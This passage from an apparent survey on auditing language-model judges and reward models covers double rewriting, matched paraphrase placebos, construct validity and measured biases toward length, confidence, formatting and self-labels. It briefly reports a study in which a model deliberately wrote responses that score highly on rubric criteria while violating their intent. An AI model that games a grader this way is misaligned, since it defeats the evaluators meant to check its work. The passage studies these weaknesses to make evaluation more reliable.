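| Shortened again | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The estimated effect of length is +2 points (5 − 3) with one rewrite and −1 (5 − 6) with two, but the true effect is zero. For a long original with the same facts and error, one rewrite gives −1 and two give +2. If half of the answers are short and half are long, both methods give an average of +0.5, so the second rewrite does not make the average more accurate.

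The samples that Reber and colleagues published include both successful and unsuccessful cancellation. Eight of them are randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations, with length as the feature. The average effect across these answers is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few to measure the effect of length, but they show what the second rewrite removes. One answer about video games, carelessly typed and mostly in lower case, rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o lengthened it. Its score was still 0.147 after GPT-4o shortened it again, so most of the improvement had come from the tidying.

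Another of the eight answers is about wrapping things in aluminium foil. In the longer rewrite, foil "will definitely" keep them from heating up in the sun, while in the shorter one it "can", so the two rewrites differ in confidence as well as length.

Off-target changes that reverse along with the feature are particularly hard to notice. In one sample, GPT-4o rewrote a positive description of a criminal justice degree to be negative, and changed what the degree "is able to" do into what it "is unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. RATE would record a sentiment effect of 0.07 for this response, but the negative version is probably also false, and a good reward model should penalize falsehood.

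The criminal justice example also shows that a useful check can miss off-target changes. Reber and colleagues compare the scores of the original texts with the scores of the same texts after both rewrites, because a difference reveals such changes. The example passes this check almost perfectly because the second rewrite restored the truth along with the positive tone.

Some texts cannot sensibly have the feature. For example, one chatbot response was a neutral question about folding clothes to the same size. After two rewrites to change its sentiment, it was about folding them so that they are "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading samples, and they acknowledge that judging rewrite quality is ultimately subjective.

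### Comparing the edit with a placebo

Yang and colleagues leave the bundle intact and measure how much the model reacts to an edit that should not matter. Their main placebo is a paraphrase that changes about as much text as the targeted edit. They calculate the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that the targeted edit changes, then have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original while changing the same share, to within half a percentage point. If none of up to 50 attempts is close enough, they generally use the closest one that changes fewer tokens than the targeted edit.

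In one case, a 28-year-old woman describes a "somewhat intense" ache in her arms after sneezing. Swapping her gender changes one of the 58 tokens. The placebo edit also changes one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

The size of the placebo affects the comparison. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that a small Llama model changed rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. An edit that changes many tokens therefore looks important when compared with a placebo that changes few, and a placebo that changes too many can hide a real effect.

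The team first tried the method on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, where the patient's gender should not affect the answer. An 8-billion-parameter model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the gender and 14.1% when they paraphrased the question. The difference is about seven questions, which is well within chance. Without the paraphrase comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like serious gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers, 7.4% after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases. This gap was statistically significant (p = 0.038), so the larger model probably reacted slightly to gender.

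Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a study that had found language models more sensitive than human experts to changes in patients' gender and writing style. MedPerturb uses 100 patient descriptions and three yes/no questions, such as whether the patient can manage at home. They tested four edits on two Llama models: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. With five measures of change, this made 120 tests. Only 5 showed a significantly larger reaction to the edit than to its matched paraphrase, and all 5 involved colourful language and the smaller model.

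The 120 tests are not fully independent, because they apply five measures to the same 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Colourful language passed on 2 of the 24.

Repeating the original prompt is a weaker control than paraphrasing it. When Yang and colleagues ran each prompt ten times, 14 of the 24 combinations changed the answers more than repeated runs did, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. An audit that allowed only for random variation between runs would have reported all 14 as effects. The two tests also use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not fully explain the drop from 14 to 2.

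Because the method dismisses so many effects, the team ran a positive control to check that it could still detect a real one. They swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after paraphrases. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant difference from paraphrasing, and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046).

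The positive control is a very easy test. Better evidence that the method can find small effects comes from an experiment in which two Qwen models classified 4,472 biographies as those of professors or nurses. Swapping the gender changed the answer only about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making a biography female clearly and consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor", by about 0.5 on average. Log-odds are a scale for probabilities on which zero means 50%, and the models were usually so confident that this shift rarely changed the answer.

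### Do the findings carry over to judges?

The models in these experiments were answering medical questions and classifying biographies, not grading, so it is still uncertain how often a judge's apparent biases would disappear if the edits were compared with matched paraphrases.

Ryu and colleagues tested judges with two edits that can be roughly compared. One made texts informal, with shortened words, stretched vowels and fillers such as "lol". The other made the same changes but used particles from regional varieties of English, such as "lah" from Singapore and "yaar" from India. Llama-3.1-8B changed 12.0% of its verdicts after the regional version and 10.6% after the version with ordinary fillers. Without the second figure, an auditor might have attributed the whole 12.0% to dialect. For the other three judges, the two versions differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Even these small gaps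 may not be due to dialect, because the regional version added a particle to every sentence, while the other added fillers to only some.

Sensitivity tests need a similar baseline, so Chen and colleagues do not interpret a judge's reaction to overclaiming if its verdicts change too much under harmless edits.

### How a placebo can mislead

A paraphrase may change the meaning. A "fairly intense" ache is arguably worse than a "somewhat intense" one, so a model could reasonably score the two differently. Such changes inflate the baseline, so a real effect of the target feature must be larger to be detected. Yang and colleagues accept this limit and read a null result as "indistinguishable from paraphrasing", not as proof that the feature has no effect.

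Estimates mostly suggest that rewording rarely changes a prompt's meaning. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-5 checked 2,400 edited benchmark prompts and judged that only five had changed in meaning. But GPT-5 agreed with human annotators 94% of the time, so the true rate could be several times higher than 0.2%. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), which tests judges with reworded instructions, also found that rewording occasionally changed the meaning slightly, and used a language model to filter out those cases.

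Grading probably requires a stricter standard than these checks. A reworded maths problem has the same meaning if it has the same answer. A reworded essay can make the same points but be less persuasive, so the paraphrase is not a placebo if the rubric includes persuasiveness.

Large edits are also harder to match in size. When the edit changed at most 5% of tokens, 97.5% of the MedPerturb paraphrases were within the tolerance, but only 22% were when it changed more than 20%. Nearly all of these larger edits were uncertain or colourful language. Every paraphrase outside the tolerance changed too little. A placebo that changes too little makes the targeted edit more likely to show an effect by comparison, so the null results for uncertain language are stronger evidence than they look, and the positive results for colourful language are weaker evidence.

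Finally, a comparison based only on the size of the changes can, like a flip rate, miss a consistent shift in one direction.

This may matter for Yang and colleagues' re-analysis of DiscrimEval, a set of 70 hypothetical decisions, such as whether to approve a request, about people of different ages, races and genders. Changing the person from White to Black moved the larger Llama model towards "yes" by 1.00 log-odds on average. None of the 14 demographic changes tested on each model had an effect significantly different from that of paraphrasing. However, all five measures ignored whether the model moved towards "yes" or "no", so this result does not rule out a consistent preference.

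Their re-analysis of Q-Pain, a test of racial bias in pain treatment, is also hard to interpret. In GPT-2 Large, an old and weak model, five comparisons between demographic groups were significant, and paraphrasing also had a significant effect in four of them. This is a good reason for suspicion, but two effects can both be significant and still differ from each other, so only a direct comparison would show whether race mattered more than wording.

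A placebo edit can also move scores more in one direction than the other, as the typing errors did in Ryu and colleagues' study, so an auditor who reports the net shift for the targeted edit should report it for the placebo too.

### What each correction repairs

| | Rewriting twice | Matched placebo |
|---|---|---|
| What it removes | Changes that the rewriter makes in both directions, such as correcting spelling | The evaluator's usual reaction to rewording of the same size |
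| What it reports | The average effect on the score, with its direction | Whether the edit changes more than a paraphrase does |
| When it fails | The rewriter makes different changes in each direction, or those changes interact with the feature | The paraphrase changes the meaning, or the edit is odd in a way that the paraphrase is not |

Rewriting twice is most useful when a language model has reworked a whole response. It adds little when a program swaps gender by replacing pronouns, because the program doesn't also tidy the prose. A placebo helps in both cases, although a well-matched one is easier to find for the pronoun swap.

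An auditor can also combine RATE's two rewrites with a paraphrase control. The auditor rewrites a response twice to get one version with the feature and one without it, then paraphrases the version without it, changing as many tokens as differ between the two versions. Suppose the scores are 6.5 with the feature, 6.0 without it and 6.3 for the paraphrase. RATE's estimate is 0.5, but paraphrasing alone adds 0.3, which leaves 0.2 for the feature. For average scores, this is the same as subtracting the paraphrase's score from the score with the feature (6.5 − 6.3).

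Neither Reber and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested this combination, but *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) used the same kind of subtraction on another problem. It studied systems that retrieve documents, condense them and answer a question from the condensed text, to measure how much the answers depend on that text already containing the correct answer. One edit replaced the correct answer in the text with a placeholder, and a placebo edit replaced other words with the same placeholder. Subtracting the placebo's effect from the first edit's effect removes the harm that the placeholder itself does.

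Combining the two corrections would not fix the criminal justice degree example. The negative version stays false however often it is rewritten, and a faithful paraphrase of the positive version is still true, so the subtraction still mixes sentiment with truth. The auditor has to check for such pairs and repair or discard them. Neither correction shows whether a feature should affect the score at all.

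### Labels that people rarely use

Naming a social group can make a text sound less natural, an off-target change that is easy to overlook. American texts often mention that a chief executive is female but seldom that one is male. Linguists call the category people mention "marked" and the one they take for granted "unmarked". White people are usually the unmarked group in such texts, so "a White CEO" sounds less natural than "a CEO".

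*Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2026) shows how this might distort an audit. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues inserted the names of six racial and ethnic groups into template sentences and had language models label the sentiment. One set of templates was entirely neutral, with sentences such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics."

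They tested ten models, which they had trained to classify sentiment, on a set of templates with mixed sentiment. Most of the models mislabelled sentences about White people as negative more often than the average across groups, and all ten mislabelled them as positive less often than average. The pattern was similar, though not uniform, on two other sets of templates and when they prompted models without training them for the task.

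Kohankhaki and colleagues think these models' apparent bias against White people is more likely a reaction to an unusual phrase. They found similar irregularities for unmarked groups in gender and sexuality. Their explanation is still a conjecture, and testing it properly would probably require training a language model from scratch on text that mentions race equally consistently for every group, which they considered too expensive.

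Rewriting twice would not help here, because changing "a White CEO" to "a Black CEO" and back still leaves the unusual phrase, "a White CEO", on one side of every comparison. A paraphrase that changes the same number of tokens is not necessarily as unusual either. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest adding a version that doesn't mention race, "a CEO", and comparing it with both "a White CEO" and "a Black CEO". If adding "White" changes the score, part of the effect may come from mentioning race at all. The control is imperfect, because "a CEO" does not refer only to White people, and an auditor may not know which groups a model treats as the default.

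An edit can imply a group instead of stating it, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with the names on their résumés. This avoids awkward wording, but names can also suggest social class.

Audits of authorship labels may have the same problem. People rarely announce that a human wrote something, so a judge that reacts to "written by a human" may be reacting to the announcement rather than to the claimed authorship. Popov's filename test included neutral names, which makes it possible to check for this.

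## When is responding to a feature a flaw?

If an auditor changes only one feature and the score changes, the auditor has shown that the evaluator responds to that feature. Calling the response a bias also claims that the evaluator should not respond to it, or should respond less strongly. Suppose a judge scores a recipe higher as a numbered list than as a paragraph. A cook might prefer the list too, and testing more recipes would not show whether the judge is wrong.

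### Matching the test to the alleged fault

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Similarly, an audit has construct validity if its paired test measures the fault the auditor says it reveals. For example, if padded answers also contain more information, a test for "verbosity bias" lacks construct validity, because a good judge would prefer those answers and so fail the test.

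The same question applies to a judge's ordinary scores. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for users of language-model judges, treats scores as valid if people can meaningfully interpret them in terms of the concept the scores are meant to assess.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in a study of AI agents working in teams. The researchers wanted to count falsehoods that agents asserted, but the judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts. An agent that wrote "my teammate gave the date as 1937, which is wrong" could count as hallucinating. A better judge would not have helped, since three capable judges' labels gave the same result when scored the same way. The error also varied between the conditions being compared, so it biased the comparison instead of just adding noise.

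To decide how an evaluator should respond to an edit, auditors have assumed that the verdict should not change, asked people to judge the same pairs, or consulted a written rubric.

### Assuming that nothing should change

By the simplest standard, responding to a feature is a flaw if editing that feature leaves quality unchanged. Every invariance test assumes this of its edits. *Inside the Unfair Judge* applies the standard to any edit that preserves an answer's facts and logic. The standard is precise and easy to apply, but it depends on the auditor correctly listing which edits are harmless. Chen and colleagues originally listed "add a hedge" among the edits that should not affect whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. They removed it when they noticed that they had listed "remove a hedge" among the edits that should affect this.

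The assumption that an edit should not change the score is easier to justify for some of the seven types of edit in *Inside the Unfair Judge* than for others. Two types rewrite the prose, and human raters confirmed that these rewrites preserved quality. Another inserts a plausible academic citation, and if the source does not exist, a judge has good reason to lower the score. The other four leave the answer alone and attach a note, such as a statement that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. A judge that cannot check a medical answer might reasonably give some weight to such a note. For these four types, the score should stay the same only if the judge's task is to grade the answer on its own merits.

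### Asking people to judge the same pairs

Human raters can show how much of an AI judge's preference readers share. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people chose text with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose in 57% of pairs, while four of the five AI judges chose it in 73–97%. By this standard, only the judges' excess preference for formatting is a flaw. But the human figure comes from only two raters and 30 pairs, so its margin of error is about 18 points. That puts its upper end at about 75%, above the lowest of those four judges' rates.

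The larger problem is that people may share the judge's bias. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer requests in an assertive or cautious style. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The crowdworkers reported too few errors overall, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. A judge that trusted assertive text as much as the crowdworkers did would match their ratings and appear unbiased.

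People also find it hard to judge one quality at a time. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters answers to the wrong request, the raters correctly marked the answers as irrelevant. But they also marked the answers as less factual, although they had been told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

The raters' task affects how far they can be trusted. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), people marked short factual answers as correct or incorrect using a reference answer. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both neutral and confident wording, and 87.0% for hedged wording. Hosking's crowdworkers had to check the facts themselves, which probably made them rely more on tone.

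Length raises the same difficulty. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs where they reached a decision. Earlier research found that people also rate longer summaries higher. We cannot tell from this agreement whether the extra length is useful or whether both judges and people mistake length for quality.

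### Consulting a written rubric

A rubric can settle questions on which raters disagree. If it asks for a summary of no more than 100 words, length matters regardless of what people prefer. The right response to the same edit can therefore differ between rubrics.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the same model with two different rubrics as two evaluators. A bias found under one rubric may not exist under the other.

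A rubric may also be too vague to define the right response. Roy and colleagues give the example of a rubric that requires answers to be "helpful, factual, and clear". A judge using it might give a high score to a fluent answer that tells customers they have 60 days to return an electronic device when the shop's policy allows 30.

To measure such weaknesses, they had a model write responses that should score well on a criterion while violating its intent. A second model, which saw neither the strategy nor the score, checked whether each high-scoring response was an exploit. About 46% of attempts succeeded. Rewriting the criteria reduced this to 36%, but agreement between judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Judges can therefore agree on how to apply a rubric that is easy to exploit.

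A rubric is not necessarily independent of human bias either. Roy and colleagues compared six methods of producing rubrics and found that none was best on every measure of quality. Five of the six derive their criteria from human preferences, so if people prefer assertive answers, these methods may produce a criterion that rewards assertiveness.

### Five features compared with human preferences

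*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the human standard to test five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

They used 100 queries for each feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated queries that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about research on language technology because such questions call for specific answers. People wrote 78 of these questions, and the other 22 were generated.

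To make each pair, GPT-4o used RATE, the double-rewriting method described earlier, first strengthening the feature and then weakening it. Four reward models and three language-model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the two rewrites. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four features, and three of the researchers judged those for vagueness because the questions required expertise.

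The two main measures are:

- skew = share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the version with more of the feature
- miscalibration = share of pairs in which the evaluator's preference differs from the human majority

Bharadwaj and colleagues compare an evaluator's skew with the human skew, the share of pairs in which people prefer the version with more of the feature. Neither 0% nor 50% is therefore the ideal skew, but the ideal miscalibration is zero.

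The averages for the four reward models were:

| Feature | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | About 15% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below the human figure | About 50% | About 41% |

The limit for length follows from the average miscalibration across all five features, which was 39.4%.

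The language-model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models did not choose it more often than people did, so a finding about sycophancy in one kind of evaluator may not apply to the other.

The human standard is less solid than it looks in the table. Raters could choose "Tie", but the published percentages appear to leave out ties and three-way splits. For length, 89 pairs remained, and the 33.7% figure matches 30 out of 89. Dropping ties removes some of the most informative cases, since a model's strong preference is especially suspicious when people see no difference.

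The raters also disagreed often. The published agreement rates imply that all three made the same choice on only 14 of the 89 length pairs. Three people choosing between the two versions at random would agree on about 22, although the "Tie" option lowers that figure. The raters as a group clearly preferred shorter answers, but the majority choice on any one pair was weak evidence of which answer was better, so even a perfect evaluator would show some miscalibration.

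The choice of raters also matters. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had chosen the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. The crowdworkers chose the version with more jargon in only 20.9% of the edited pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when an edit isolates it.

Some pairs may also differ in more than the target feature. In the paper's example for length, the longer answer about exercise adds details on jogging, a daily duration and the stress hormone cortisol. The instruction the paper prints for removing structure is the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, both versions may have kept their lists.

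### How a strong preference can match human judgment

Skew describes how often an evaluator prefers the feature, while miscalibration describes whether it does so on the same pairs as people. If a model and the human majority each choose the structured version in 90 of 100 pairs, they can disagree on at most 20, because each chose the plain version only 10 times. Writing *m* for the model's skew and *h* for the human skew, as proportions:

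|m − h| ≤ miscalibration ≤ the smaller of (m + h) and (2 − m − h)

A large gap in skew therefore guarantees some miscalibration, but a large skew does not.

The result for structure is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. If the reward models and people had each chosen the structured version for a random 89.5% of pairs, they would have disagreed on about 19%. They actually disagreed on about 15%, or 12.6% according to a more exact figure from Bharadwaj and colleagues. Most of the agreement therefore comes from a shared preference for structure, and does not show that the models recognise which answers are better as prose.

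The reverse is true for sycophancy. The reward models chose the agreeable version about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on about 41% of pairs. Random choices at the same rates would produce about 50% disagreement. An auditor who compared only how often each chose the agreeable version would have missed the disagreement on individual pairs.

### Why confidence needs a two-by-two test

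How an evaluator should respond to some features depends on the rest of the answer. Confident wording, for example, helps readers if the answer is correct but misleads them if it is wrong. An audit of confidence should therefore test both confident and hedged wording on both correct and incorrect answers.

One way to define the ideal response is to treat the wording as a probability and apply the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. In the version used here, higher is better:

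score = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Suppose confident wording conveys a 90% chance of being right and hedged wording conveys 60%.

| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Hedged | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Effect of confidence | +0.15 | −0.45 |

The desired result is an interaction, which means that the effect of confidence depends on whether the answer is correct. Here the interaction is 0.15 − (−0.45) = 0.60. If 75% of the answers in the audit are correct, the two effects average to zero. A judge that ignores confidence also has an average effect of zero, so an audit that pools correct and incorrect answers cannot distinguish it from the ideal judge.

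Zero effect is still the right standard for some tasks. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* introduced EMBER, a benchmark that includes 2,000 answers to factual questions, each in a neutral, a confident and a hedged version. The judge sees a reference answer and decides only whether the response is correct. "I'm not sure, but" does not make a correct answer wrong, so the wording should not affect this verdict. The paper reports results separately for correct and incorrect answers, which also shows whether the effect of wording depends on correctness. GPT-4o, for example, accepted hedged answers less often than neutral ones whether or not they were correct, which is a penalty for hedging rather than a reward for justified confidence.

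A judge without a reference answer may show no interaction because it cannot tell which answers are correct, rather than because it treats confidence wrongly. The auditor can check this by having the judge grade the neutral versions for correctness. Hedging is also appropriate when a correct answer was a lucky guess, so an auditor who wants to reward honest uncertainty needs to know how strong the evidence was as well as whether the answer was right.

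### Verifying that an edit leaves quality unchanged

In an October 2026 audit of five judges of AI-edited images, Huang and colleagues checked whether the changes they used to test the judges were harmless. Each judge saw an original image, an instruction such as "remove the car", and the edited result, then rated the edit from 1 to 10 on each of following the instruction, editing quality and preserving detail. The team had 1,196 edits and tested 13 cues that should not affect the ratings. Ten of the cues altered the image, for example by adding a border, a caption or a small sticker.

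Three AI validators checked 110 images per cue. One of them, Gemini 3.5, was also one of the five judges. Each validator compared the image with and without the cue and answered four questions about whether the cue had changed the edit's quality or the scene's meaning. An image passed a validator only if all four answers were "no".

The team also tested the validators. It measured false alarms with a sham edit that only re-saved the image in a compressed format, and measured misses by deliberately damaging images. When the team blended the edited area a quarter of the way back to the original, Gemini 3.5 detected the change in about half of cases, and it detected most complete reversals. GPT-4o-mini caught most blurring but detected fewer than one in ten reversals at any strength, so its approval is weak evidence that the requested edit is still in the image.

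People also checked 30 images for each of the ten cues and judged whether the cue had changed how well the edit met the request, answering "No", "Slightly" or "Yes". Only "Yes" counted as a failure. For five of the cues, the checkers did not know which cue they were judging, and sham edits were mixed in.

One cue, the inset, was doubtful. It was an enlarged copy of the edited area pasted into a corner, and it had 2 failures in 30, or 11 if "Slightly" also counted, while the sham edits had none by either measure. Huang and colleagues reported the inset results separately and left them out of their totals. The other four cues in that blinded set had no failures, but with only 30 images each, their true failure rates could plausibly be as high as about 10%.

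They then repeated the main analysis using only images that had passed both Gemini 3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. All 24 effects that were statistically significant in both analyses kept the same direction. This check is limited because it leaves out any effect that stopped being significant and uses only about 50 images for each judge and cue, down from about 600. The sample shrank mainly because the validators had been run on so few images. Huang and colleagues use the check to confirm the direction of the effects, not their size.

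Another check removed images where a cue could interfere with the request, such as brightening an image when the instruction concerned its colours or lighting. With Gemini 3.5 as the judge, brightening lowered the total of the three ratings by 1.65 points on the removed images but by only 0.16 on the rest, a drop that could be due to chance. Most of Gemini's lower scoring of brightened images may therefore have been a reasonable response to a spoiled edit. The other four judges still scored brightened images significantly lower after the check.

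The human checks also covered less than the judges rated. Checkers were instructed to ignore stickers and other overlays as long as the requested edit was intact. But a sticker may justify lowering a rating for editing quality or preserving detail, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The clearest evidence of a flaw is therefore the drop in the rating for following the instruction, which was 0.63 to 1.04 points across the five judges even though the sticker never covered the edited area.

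Cues in the judge's prompt avoid this problem because they leave the image unchanged. In one test, the judges chose between two edits after reading a made-up statement that 90% of human evaluators preferred one of them. The judges' agreement with human preferences fell by 19 to 29 percentage points when the statement favoured the edit people had actually rejected, and rose by 4 to 26 points when it favoured the one they had preferred.

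## What have audits found about length, confidence and framing?

Audits of the same feature often disagree, sometimes about the direction of the effect. Most of the results below come from judges released in 2024 or 2025, so they describe older judges rather than current ones. The main exceptions are a test of authorship labels on ten judges, eight of them from 2026, and a comparison of the open models Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. "Framing" here means information that accompanies an answer, such as its author's identity or an earlier reviewer's opinion.

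### Length

*Judging the Judges* tested five judges between April and June 2025. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer, then expanded it with instructions to elaborate without adding new facts. The average length rose from 64 to 178 words. The judges compared the two versions and could call a tie. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

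| Judge | Simple prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning, a rubric and both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures, but with 50 pairs the margin of error could be as large as ±0.28. With the simple prompt, only Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred longer answers, and Claude's apparent preference for shorter ones could be due to chance.

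Another problem is that in 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. The scoring used actual length, so in those pairs a judge that chose the longer answer was choosing the one without the elaboration. The human check described earlier covered only formatting, so we don't know whether readers would have found the extra text useful.

As a sensitivity test, the study cut 25 long answers to about 40% of their length. With the simple prompt, the judges chose the complete answer in 88–100% of pairs. A judge that only rewarded length would also pass this test, so the result is not very informative about Llama or the two Gemini models. It is more informative about GPT-4o and Claude, which showed no clear preference for length in the other test.

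The study mainly compared nine ways of reducing bias. The combined method in the last column raised Claude's agreement with human votes on 400 MT-Bench comparisons from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, but it also shifted both judges towards longer answers. Some of that shift may be chance because there were so few length pairs, but no method reduced the preference for length across all five judges. Better agreement with human labels therefore doesn't show that a prompt has removed a bias.

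The paper's largest effect is what it calls "style bias", which ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test covered only formatting. It compared the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, in both orders, and did not vary tone, formality or confidence. The preference also depended on the subject. Claude chose Markdown every time for maths questions but had no net preference in creative writing. Headings and lists probably help readers more in a worked solution than in a story, so part of the preference may be justified. The human comparison is too weak to show whether it is, because one of the two raters was the paper's author and the two agreed on only 53% of pairs.

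A much larger test, which used a smaller edit, found a smaller effect. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a language model added a few explanatory or transitional phrases to each of 4,500 answers. The average score given by Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.84 to 6.00 out of ten. The paper's standard errors suggest a margin of about 0.04 either way, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Human raters found that the padding preserved quality.

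That test lacked a placebo rewrite. Another edit in the same study added scholarly vocabulary and raised the average by almost the same amount, 0.17. Both rises could come from the polish that a language model adds whenever it rewrites text.

The most recent test of length is in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which examines why Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B score research proposals differently. The researchers chose the 24 proposals with the most unusual gaps between the two judges' scores. Another model compressed each proposal to about 69% of its original length, and both judges scored every version three times. Compression left the gap almost unchanged (+0.02 standard deviations).

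This null result is evidence that length does not explain most of the disagreement between the two versions of the judge. It does not show that either version ignores length, because if both took a full point off every compressed proposal, the gap between them would not change.

There is less evidence on reward models. In the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues described earlier, four reward models chose the longer version more often than people did.

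### Confidence

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* also had a model rewrite the same 24 proposals without hedges or rhetorical emphasis, while keeping the length almost constant. The gap between the two Gemma versions changed by 0.04 standard deviations (−0.06 to +0.15). Because this is the change in a gap, it would not show a preference for confidence that both versions shared. The edit also made the text more confident by removing words like "may" and less confident by removing words like "crucially" and "dramatically", so the two effects could cancel even within a single judge's scores.

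Older work found clearer effects. In 2024, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, was biased against phrases that express a degree of certainty, especially phrases expressing uncertainty. The bias appeared both when judges graded one answer and when they compared two.

A general bias against phrases like "I'm certain that" suggests that part of the penalty comes from adding any remark about certainty, because a judge that only rewarded confidence would score answers with such phrases higher. An auditor could check this by adding a phrase of similar length that expresses no degree of certainty, such as "In answer to the question".

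Misunderstanding hedges is unlikely to explain the judges' reactions. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick estimated how probable speakers thought their statements were, based on sentences with different hedges. Its estimates rose steadily from phrases like "highly unlikely" to "almost certain". The test didn't involve grading, but it shows that at least one model used as a judge can distinguish fairly finely between hedges.

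Using those distinctions correctly is harder. The judges in the 2024 study reacted to hedges that should not have mattered, while the judges Chen and colleagues tested missed most cases where a hedge that did matter had been removed. These results come from different judges and different years, so they do not prove that any one judge makes both mistakes. An audit could test this by giving the same judge both tasks.

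### Labels that name the author

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour work that carries their own label. The study avoided generated prose because a judge might recognise its own. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The same ten then rated the sets from 1 to 7 on originality, depth, coherence and whether the story was worth telling.

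For each judge, the team formed 40 pairs of sets, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had rated nearly equally without labels. The judge then rated every set again, once labeled "your own selection" and once attributed to "another language model", and repeated each rating three times.

The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. The effect was 0.53 on originality (95% interval 0.47 to 0.60) and 0.57 on depth (0.50 to 0.65). The true author made no detectable difference. When the sets had no labels, judges appeared to prefer their own, but this preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores.

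Every judge rated sets higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label, but comparison with the unlabelled ratings reveals different patterns:

| Judge | Change with "own" label | Change with "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Gemini rewarded one label and penalised the other. Claude rewarded its own label without penalising the other, GPT-5.5 penalised the other label without rewarding its own, and Llama gave lower scores when either label was present. An audit that compared the two labels only with each other would have found the same kind of bias in all four models.

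The design had no neutral label, such as "a selection", to measure the effect of adding any attribution. It also had no label naming a human author, so it cannot show whether judges mark down only other language models or anyone other than themselves.

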